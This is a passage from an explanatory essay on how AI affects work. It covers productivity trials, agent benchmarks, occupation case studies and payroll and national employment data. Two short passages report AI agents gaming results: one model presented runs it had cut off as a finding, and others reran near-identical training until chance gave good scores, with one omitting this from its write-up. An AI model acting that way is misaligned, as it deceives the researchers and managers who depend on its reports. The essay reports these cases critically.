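Like Mokhtarian's passive reasons for continued travel, physical and legal limits can preserve human work but not add to it. They keep the automated share of work below 100%, but the number of jobs also depends on demand. If these limits held the automated share at 80% and AI cost a tenth of the human wage, human hours would rise by 35% with a demand elasticity of 1.5 and fall by 62% with an elasticity of 0.5.

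## Experiments with AI on single tasks and whole projects

Most experiments with AI are as short and narrow as the telecommuting pilots were. Some test people working with an AI tool, and others test an agent working alone. AI improves so quickly that the results may be out of date within months.

In an early study, *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that more than 5,000 customer support staff resolved about 14% more queries an hour with an AI assistant. The assistant only suggested replies, so we can learn little from the study about agents that can finish a job themselves.

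### Software developers with and without AI

METR ran a trial with software developers between February and June 2025. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When it allowed AI, they mostly used a code editor with the Claude models of the time.

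The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers thought AI was helping them much more than it was, so workers' own estimates of the time they save are weak evidence. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives both sets of results:

| Developers | Start of trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 experienced developers | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
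| 10 of the same developers | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest AI saved time, but neither rules out that it made no difference. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because more developers than before refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI.

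A trial can miss a large saving if a few tasks are left out. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and one that AI cuts from 20 hours to two. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 38, a saving of 32%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

The telecommuting pilots probably attracted people with long commutes, who had the most to gain. In METR's second trial, by contrast, the people who expected to gain most from AI stayed away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others.

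AI also changed the tasks themselves. Some developers said that their code quality, or how much testing and documentation they did, depended on whether they could use AI, and some chose different kinds of work. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long the first task took. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The best agents have improved a lot since then, so neither trial is a good guide to how much time they save now.

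### Freelance projects from start to finish

Other researchers test whether an agent can complete a whole project without human help. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, created the Remote Labor Index for this purpose. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 each.

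One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

The best score has risen quickly. The mid-2026 figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the latest figures, which Anthropic published in November.

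| Date | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models account for only part of the rise in scores. By mid-2026 the testers were giving agents a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Companies can do the same, so the gains from this setup are real, but the scores from 2025 and 2026 do not compare models under equal conditions.

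A client who tries an agent first still has to pay a professional when the agent fails. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt cost that much and a professional charged $580, trying the agent first would raise the average cost to about $640 at a success rate of 15.8%. At 41.3%, it would lower the cost to about $490. Trying the agent first starts to save money at a success rate of about 26%, so a modest improvement could make it worthwhile. Clients could save money sooner by giving agents only the kinds of projects that agents do well.

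This calculation leaves out the cost of checking the work, which can be considerable. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that did not match it. The client would have to open the model to notice the mismatch. Judging the work also requires the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to do such checks, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%.

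Agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer, whereas in coding they do worse on longer tasks. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A designer's job may therefore be safer if it includes one short task that AI can't do than if it consists only of long tasks that AI can do.

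### Good parts and failed wholes

An agent can do most parts of a project well and still fail nearly every project, for the same reason that jobs with many essential tasks are hard to automate completely. The table assumes that a project has ten independent and equally difficult parts, and that the client rejects it if any part is bad.

| Success on each part | Success on the whole project |
|---|---|
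| 69.2% | 2.5% |
| 83.1% | 16% |
| 91.5% | 41% |
| 99% | 90% |

In this example, an agent that improves by about a third on each part completes 16 times as many projects, the same increase that the Remote Labor Index recorded in a year. The parts of real projects, like the tasks in real jobs, are not independent, but the example helps explain why scores on whole projects can stay close to zero for a long time and then climb steeply.

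The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap in its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks based on what its staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

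The missing 35% included some of the most important requirements. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a major finding about those models, which someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed.

Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The 65% therefore leaves out Epoch's clearest case of substitution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November, and again none of the six met the standard for employees.

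Work that fails this standard can still save time if an employee can repair it quickly. If an article takes five hours to write, a flawed draft that takes two hours to check and correct saves three. If finding the mistakes takes six hours, writing the article from scratch is faster. Neither Epoch's scores nor the Remote Labor Index measures repair time.

### AI as a researcher

Two tests from October 2026 led to very different conclusions about whether AI can do AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. They created eight research problems and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. The model or expert described an experiment, a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it, and the model or expert then decided what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip for training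 AI.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing each attempt needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 20 hours and the model took 10, the model was twice as efficient. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

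*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. The invention had to match a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but only 15% after Epoch allowed for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

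Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their own reasoning shows they knew this would be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention the repeated runs in its write-up. A research manager would therefore have to check everything such an agent reported, which would use up some of the time saved.

The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the results:

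- **Goals.** In *TasteVal*, models could see how well each attempt scored, and could do well by combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two older models on four of the problems, and their efficiency fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance.
- **Standard of comparison.** *TasteVal* compared models with experts who had the same time and equipment. Epoch compared them with a successful published technique, and most human researchers would probably also fail to match one on demand.
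- **Models.** Opus 5.5 is newer than the two models that Epoch asked to invent a technique.

Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 final submissions from models and found no wholly new methods. They found none in the experts' submissions either, so this does not show that people are more inventive. When Epoch tried newer models that had probably learned about the human technique in training, the models still did not match the technique's results, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem in Epoch's test.

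Choosing a research question may be harder for AI than designing a study to answer it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Fable 5 had to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, and it agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

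Most of these tests compare AI working alone with people working alone. Jaffe and Sherburn, for instance, did not let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This is a sensible way to find out whether AI can replace a researcher. But an expert working with Opus 5.5 might do better than either alone, and we would learn more about complementarity by testing the two together.

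### From a task to a job

Even a perfect measurement of the time AI saves would not show its effect on employment, which also depends on demand. Suppose every task at a software firm takes 18% less time, as METR estimated for its returning developers, and AI costs a tenth of the wage for each hour it replaces. In the one-product model, human hours fall by 10% if the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 and rise by 7% if it is 1.5. METR's experiment could not measure this response because its developers worked on tasks they had chosen themselves, without customers who might order more at a lower price.

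The Remote Labor Index leaves out new demand because it includes only projects that professionals had completed, worth about $580 on average. A small business that would pay $50 for an advertisement, but never $580, does not appear in the sample. Pilot studies that followed a fixed group of travellers missed newcomers in the same way. If an agent makes the $50 advertisement, total output grows without any designer losing or gaining work.

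Experiments also take the organisation of work as given. METR allowed or forbade AI one task at a time, so a team could not rearrange itself around agents, hire fewer junior developers or take on a larger project. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in tests like the Remote Labor Index are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a profession. Before each task starts, somebody has already found the client, agreed what to make and collected the files.

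A firm might reorganise so that agents need less of this help, in which case the tests would understate replacement. It might also create jobs for people who supervise agents or deal with the extra customers, in which case the tests would overstate replacement. An experiment lasting a few weeks cannot show which effect is larger.

### Mathematicians and AI proofs

Mathematics and theoretical computer science already show how people's work changes when AI starts to produce important results. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in an account quoted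 by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

The proof is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to check by reading, but it is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the Lean and Mathlib communities, several independent checks confirmed the proof within a day. By November 25 there was also a version of 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that he confirmed this version by computer.

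Lean spares mathematicians much of the difficulty that clients have in checking an agent's design work. A mathematician still has to make sure the formal statement means what it should, but a computer can check the proof. This may be one reason AI has advanced so much faster in mathematics than on Epoch's office tasks. It also means people may not be needed to check proofs for much longer.

Three days after the Riemann proof, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect every point in a network with the smallest total length. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had sought such a method for decades. In a passage quoted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated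 by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own role was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

In both cases people still had work to do, but AI had taken over much of what mathematicians are best known for. This is substitution if we count only the hours spent looking for a proof, but it may be modification if we count all the hours mathematicians work, because they can spend the time they save on choosing problems and making results understandable. Whether universities will pay as many people to do that also depends on teaching and public funding.

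*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Almost all respondents answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and therefore before the Riemann proof.

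The survey measures expectations, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Some may expect fewer jobs, while others may not want a career tidying up proofs that AI has found. Either group could leave before any university cuts a post, so the number of young mathematicians could fall even if demand for them does not.

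## Employment data on AI: occupations, payrolls and the whole economy

Experiments measure how much time AI saves on a task, but only employment data also reflect customers ordering more, firms reorganising and workers changing jobs. As with travel, broader data capture more of these effects but make their cause harder to identify. A single occupation is the easiest place to start, because we can ask how much of the work a machine took over, how demand responded and what else changed.

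### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the number of active American radiologists has since grown by about 10%. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025.

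Hinton was much closer to the truth about what AI could do. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a model released in 2017 could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Hinton later said his forecast concerned only image analysis. Forecasters of telecommuting had made a similar mistake when they assumed that everyone who could work at home would do so.

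AI has taken over only a small part of radiologists' work. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. One company's software writes the conclusions of radiologists' reports, which its co-founder says saves them almost an hour a shift. That would automate about 10% of a ten-hour shift.

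Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If total scans rose by that much and radiologists saved one hour in ten, hospitals would still need 12.5% more radiologist hours.

Cheaper and faster imaging probably caused some of this growth, but there are other explanations. Many more Americans have turned 65, and older people have at least twice as many scans as others, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). More people have health insurance, and fear of malpractice suits also leads to more scans. Radiology is weak evidence that AI creates work for doctors because the work, like driving, grew largely for reasons unrelated to the technology that was supposed to replace it.

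The number of radiologists is also a poor measure of demand, because it depends on how many training places hospitals offer. The economist Joshua Gans cites figures from the article in Works in Progress showing a record 1,208 places in 2025 and average pay 48% higher than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over those years, so radiologists' real pay rose by only about a tenth. But employers were still struggling to fill posts in May 2026, when 1,470 of 7,469 advertised jobs had been open for more than 60 days. A modest fall in demand would reduce the number of unfilled jobs before it put any radiologist out of work.

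### Bank tellers

A transaction cost the bank 27 cents at a cash machine and $1.07 with a teller, according to the writer David Oks, quoted by the investment firm Marcellus. Yet the number of American bank tellers grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the Ford School's *Automated teller machine*.

The economist James Bessen explained this by the growth in bank branches. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together, these changes meant about 7% fewer urban tellers, instead of the 35% fewer that banks would have needed with the old number of branches. The new branches made up for about four-fifths of the lost jobs. Cash machines were only part of the reason for this growth, because Congress also made it easier in 1994 for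 banks to open branches in other states, and the population was growing.

The number of bank tellers fell after 2010, to fewer than 400,000 by 2022. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) attributes the fall to mobile banking. Cash machines took over one task in the branch, whereas banking apps gave customers less reason to visit at all. Demand for tellers depended on those visits, so tellers lost work even though the apps could not do everything they did.

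In *Vanguard Chief Economist* (2026), the economist Adam Schickling says AI's effect on jobs is still in an "ATM phase". If the comparison is right, we could infer little about the long run from several years of stable employment. But the ATM phase lasted about 40 years, and AI is improving much faster than cash machines did.

### Translators

Translation is a closer match to what AI can do, since most of the work is turning one text into another. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared local labour markets across the United States from 2010 to 2023. Translator employment grew by about 0.7 percentage points less for each additional percentage point of growth in Google Translate use. They estimated that the country had about 28,000 fewer translation jobs than it would have had without machine translation.

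The total number of translators still grew, because demand for translation was rising for other reasons. The total therefore hid the replacement, just as total driving hid the effect of telecommuting. Most of the period came before modern chatbots, so the study provides little evidence about how well translators can compete with them.

Cheaper translation creates new activity. When eBay introduced automatic translation of its listings, international exports through the site rose by 17.5%, according to Fortune. The extra trade gave sellers more parcels to pack and carriers more to deliver, but it created no work for translators because software had translated the listings.

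### Call centres

The workforce data company Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Revelio has 70 quarterly figures going back to 2009, and employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The most recent of these falls was the steepest.

Call centre employment began to decline in rich countries as AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, it used to grow in step with other office jobs, but since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 it has stalled or fallen while those jobs have kept growing. A general slowdown in office work can't explain this difference, but another change specific to call centres could, such as firms moving more customer service to websites.

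In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell by 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). But Philippine contact centres and related businesses employed 1.68 million people in 2025, up from 1.62 million in 2024. The industry expects to employ about 1.73 million in 2026, according to Quiambao (2026).

Both trends can be real if work is moving to the Philippines faster than AI is replacing it there. AI may even help work move there. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. A company might then replace an American employee with a lower-paid Filipino one who uses AI, and employment would fall in the United States and rise in the Philippines.

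Job growth in Philippine outsourcing is also slowing. In July 2026 the industry association IBPAP forecast between 1.85 million and 2.14 million jobs by 2028 across all outsourced office services, down from its earlier target of 2.5 million. These services employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. But The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) notes that reaching the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year, compared with 3.7% in 2025. The cut may therefore correct an unrealistic target rather than reflect the effect of AI.

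Some of the reported jobs may be held by suspended staff. Philippine employers can suspend staff for up to six months without dismissing them, a practice known as "floating status". *The Philippine Paradox* (Nearshore Americas, 2026) describes allegations that one company suspended at least 1,500 people after losing a client. Contact centres added 60,000 jobs in 2025, 40 times that number, so floating status probably does not explain the growth.

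Demand for call centre work may respond little to price. *Where will call center workers go* argues that the number of calls to answer is close to fixed, and that each costs $2 to $10 with a human and pennies with AI. Customers might call more often if they never had to wait, but few would call their bank without needing to. If the number of calls is fixed, a 5.3% fall in staff would mean that AI had taken over about 5% of the work. If employment would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, AI's share would be about 12%.

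That range makes it hard to compare the job losses with experiments. In the early study of customer support, an AI assistant helped staff resolve 14% more queries an hour. If every call centre had gained that much and the number of queries had stayed the same, employers would have needed 12% fewer staff. The actual loss is either less than half that or almost the same, depending on how fast employment would have grown without AI.

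People who leave call centres rarely move into the better office jobs that are still growing. Revelio finds that in middle-income countries only 10.8% of those who move go into technical support, software and similar roles, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Many former call centre workers would therefore be worse off even if all of them found jobs.

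### Four occupations compared

| Occupation | What machines took over | How demand changed | What else changed | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | A small part of the job, such as drafting reports | Caseloads rose by 25% | Older patients, wider insurance, limits on training places | Up about 10% in a decade |
| Bank tellers | Handling cash, then many reasons to visit a branch | Urban branches grew by 43%, then customers went online | Population growth, new rules on branches | Doubled by 2010, then fell by more than a third |
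| Translators | Much routine text | Cheaper translation increased trade, but software did the extra translating | Rising demand for translation | Grew more slowly than they would have |
| Call centre workers | Perhaps 5% to 12% of the work | Probably little response to price | Work moved between countries | Down 5.3% worldwide since 2023 |

The share of work automated does not fully explain these results. Banks needed a third fewer tellers per branch but kept most of their tellers, while call centres seem to have lost jobs even though a much smaller share of their work was automated. Banks could open more branches, but few customers want more calls to customer service.

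### Freelance platforms

Clients can stop hiring freelancers immediately, without dismissing anyone, so effects on freelance work should appear early. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied about 1.4 million job adverts on a large freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared writing and coding, where ChatGPT could help, with work that needed more manual effort, such as editing audio and video.

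The study used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed after ChatGPT's release. Within eight months, adverts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to those for the other work. The remaining adverts described more complex jobs and offered higher pay, as we would expect if clients had begun to use AI for the simple ones.

The method removes anything that affected all freelancers equally, such as a general fall in spending. It can't remove a slump in one kind of work, and technology companies were cutting back at the time. Adverts also don't show who did the work instead. A marketing manager who writes a blog post with ChatGPT replaces a freelancer but takes on an extra task, so the fall in adverts overstates the fall in human hours. Even so, 21% in eight months is a much faster change than any found among employees.

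### Young workers in American payrolls

The most prominent evidence on employees comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. It divides occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, using ratings of how much a language model could help with each occupation's tasks.

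Overall employment in these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%, so there was no general loss of exposed jobs. The picture was different for workers aged 22 to 25:

| Workers aged 22–25 | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | −11% |
| Three least exposed fifths of occupations | +10% |
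| All occupations | −2% |

If young workers' employment in exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, it would be 110% of its earlier level instead of 89%, so it is 19% lower than it would have been. Experienced workers had no similar gap.

The first version of the paper, in August 2025, reported a gap of 13%, but that estimate came from a statistical model that accounted for events affecting each firm, while the 19% is a simple comparison. The same comparison gave 15% in July 2025, so the gap grew by four percentage points in 11 months. The newest within-firm estimates also point to a decline, but their precision varies with the sample.

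Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed jobs, but that measure excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

The researchers also divided Claude conversations in each occupation into those in which the AI does the task and those in which it helps a person do it. In occupations where the AI did the task more often, by one standard deviation, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less. In occupations where it more often helped a person, young workers saw no such slowdown, and employment of people over 40 grew slightly faster. Interest rates or a slump in technology hiring would not obviously produce this pattern.

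### Rival explanations for the gap

Other researchers have suggested that rising interest rates explain the decline better than AI does. Rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms often stop hiring when borrowing becomes expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates affect employment in general but poorly explain a decline concentrated among new entrants.

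They tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other respect. The table shows how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell below growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Characteristic held constant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
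| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Allowing for interest rates makes almost no difference. The measure of sensitivity to rates relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the rate rises affected office work. But the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which is harder to explain by interest rates.

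Telecommuting is another possible explanation for the apparent effect of AI. Young staff may learn less when their colleagues work at home, so employers may prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, and found that telecommuting accounts for much of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it accounts for little of the effect in the ADP data, even when they closely followed Lambert and Schindler's method.

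Education matters most. Controlling for it halves the gap, and after controlling for all three characteristics, the gap is no longer clearly different from zero. This result is hard to interpret because exposed occupations employ so many graduates. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, comparing only occupations with similar numbers of graduates removes part of AI's effect. But if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the smaller estimate is the better one.

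The timing is also ambiguous. Exposed occupations grew unusually fast early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and then lost about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 left young workers in exposed jobs below their relative position in 2018 and 2019, and most of that further fall came after ChatGPT's release.

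Five other ratings of exposure give similar results, with employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth falling by 10% to 13%. This makes it unlikely that one odd set of ratings produced the gap, but every rating describes an occupation, so none shows whether a particular employer uses AI.

A bigger concern is that the gap looks much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, according to the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The comparable gap in the ADP data was 13.2 points. ADP's customers tend to be large firms, so young people may have found similar work in smaller companies outside the sample.

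We can still use the ADP figures to put an upper limit on the job losses. The two most exposed groups employed about 57% of the young workers in November 2022. A gap of 21 percentage points in their growth equals 12% of all young workers' jobs, and young workers are less than a tenth of the sample. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the loss would be at most about 1.2% of total employment in these firms. That is serious for people starting a career, but growth in other jobs can easily hide it in the total.

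### Danish workers who use chatbots

To find out whether AI is responsible, researchers need to know who uses it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard combined surveys with Danish government records of pay, hours and occupations. Their latest survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, customer support staff, journalists and teachers.

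Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar people who did not use them, and those who used chatbots without encouragement earned 4% more. Each group already had the same lead before ChatGPT existed, so the higher pay does not show that chatbots complemented their work. The English travel survey had a similar problem, since people who already lived far from work were more likely to telecommute.

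Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's pay and hours changed after November 2022. They found no difference after two years, and their estimates ruled out an average effect larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 8% had new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output, and the share was 17% where employers promoted AI. These answers help explain how AI can save workers time without changing their hours.

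Users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may help people enter better-paid work by giving them knowledge they lack. But people often change occupation because they have found a better job, so comparing them with a group that includes people who didn't change probably exaggerates AI's contribution.

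### Reconciling the American and Danish results

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment fell among young workers in exposed Danish occupations. It fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, which suggests that firms' own use of AI did not cause the decline.

AI could still have played a part if firms stopped hiring because of what they expected it to do soon. Employers might have done so whether or not they had adopted AI, in which case comparing adopters with non-adopters would not reveal the effect. Firms that use AI could also take customers from those that don't, reducing employment at the second group. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were small, because firms that adopted chatbots did not grow or shrink unusually. That rules out most competition for customers, but firms of both kinds could still have cut hiring in anticipation of AI.

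The Danish records also end earlier, in December 2024, when most people used AI by asking a chatbot questions. The American records continue to June 2026 and cover the period when agents spread. The spread of agents could explain why the American gap has kept growing, but not why it first appeared, since ADP's figures already showed a large gap by 2024.

AI was therefore probably not the main cause of the early decline in hiring, at least in Denmark. It is a more plausible cause of the widening since 2025, but confirming this would take a study that tracks employers' use of agents as closely as Humlum and Vestergaard tracked chatbots.

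Most evidence from other countries is based on exposure to AI rather than actual use. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that researchers have found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in Britain as well as the United States. The bank Goldman Sachs found slower job growth in exposed industries since late 2022, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States, according to an August 2026 account of its report on the Korean news site Newsway. Interest rates rose in all of these countries around the same time, which could also explain the similarity.

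### The whole economy

National totals include every new task, new firm and lost job, and they show no sign of mass unemployment caused by AI. In June 2026 the Budget Lab at Yale University found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment or unemployment. An International Labour Organization review that month concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited. The Straits Times, which reports both findings, adds that totals cannot show how strong hiring would have been without AI.

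Productivity has not surged either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, which was at the low end of the range of growth rates over the previous two years. If AI were already replacing a large part of human work, we would expect output per hour to rise unusually fast.

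Labour's share of income has fallen. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income (all the income earned in the country) in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half.

Automation should lower labour's share of income, as Acemoglu and Restrepo argued, but so can many other things. The share had been drifting down since about 1970, long before ChatGPT. It excludes self-employed people's income, so it falls when employees start their own businesses. The AI boom can also lower it without replacing any workers, because technology companies' heavy spending on data centres immediately raises chipmakers' profits.

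AI's effect on total employment is hard to isolate for the same reason that researchers struggled to find telecommuting's effect in national traffic figures. If AI had eliminated the full 1.2% of jobs at the firms in ADP's sample, their employment would have grown by about 7% without it instead of 6%. To detect that difference, we would have to estimate to within a percentage point how much employment would have grown without AI, over years that included high inflation, rising interest rates and the recovery from a pandemic.

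AI's effect on productivity is no easier to detect. If AI caused a quarter of the latest increase in productivity, it would have added about half a percentage point. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Scoring the predictions

The travel record led to four predictions about AI and work. Employment data can test three of them, at least for the share of work that AI has taken over so far.

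| Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Studies of single tasks overstate replacement | Holds in Denmark to 2024, unclear for call centres |
| Totals change less than their parts | Holds for the whole workforce, only partly for young workers |
| Work that AI can closely replace declines most | Mostly holds |
| Adoption lags behind capability | Employment data can't test it |

The Danish data are the best support for the first prediction, because the same people reported saving time and worked the same hours. In call centres, the answer depends on an unknown rate of growth. For freelance writing, nobody measured how much time AI saved on the same jobs, so we cannot tell whether the 21% fall in adverts was larger or smaller than a study of single tasks would suggest.

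In the ADP data, total employment has changed less than employment within particular groups, and it grew even in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, growth in less exposed jobs made up for only about two-thirds of the decline in exposed ones. The prediction assumed that people who lose one kind of work find another. This seems to be harder for people who have not yet had a first job in the field. Former call centre workers in middle-income countries also face difficulty, and often have to accept lower pay.

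Several independent sources support the third prediction. Call centres lost jobs while other office work grew, adverts for freelance writing and coding fell more than those for manual freelance work, and young workers fared worst in jobs where people use AI to do tasks outright. None of these comparisons proves that AI was the cause, but the pattern would be unlikely if AI had played no part.

The history of bank tellers is a reason to be cautious about that prediction. Mobile banking eliminated more teller jobs than cash machines had, although an app is no better than a cash machine at counting out money. An occupation whose tasks AI does badly can therefore still shrink if customers stop needing the place or product it serves. Lists that rate an occupation's exposure to AI by its tasks would not capture this.

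The record so far also comes from a time when people still did most of the work in nearly every occupation. If agents begin to do more of the new work that AI creates, as translation software did on eBay, the first two predictions could fail.

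## How fast substitution spreads

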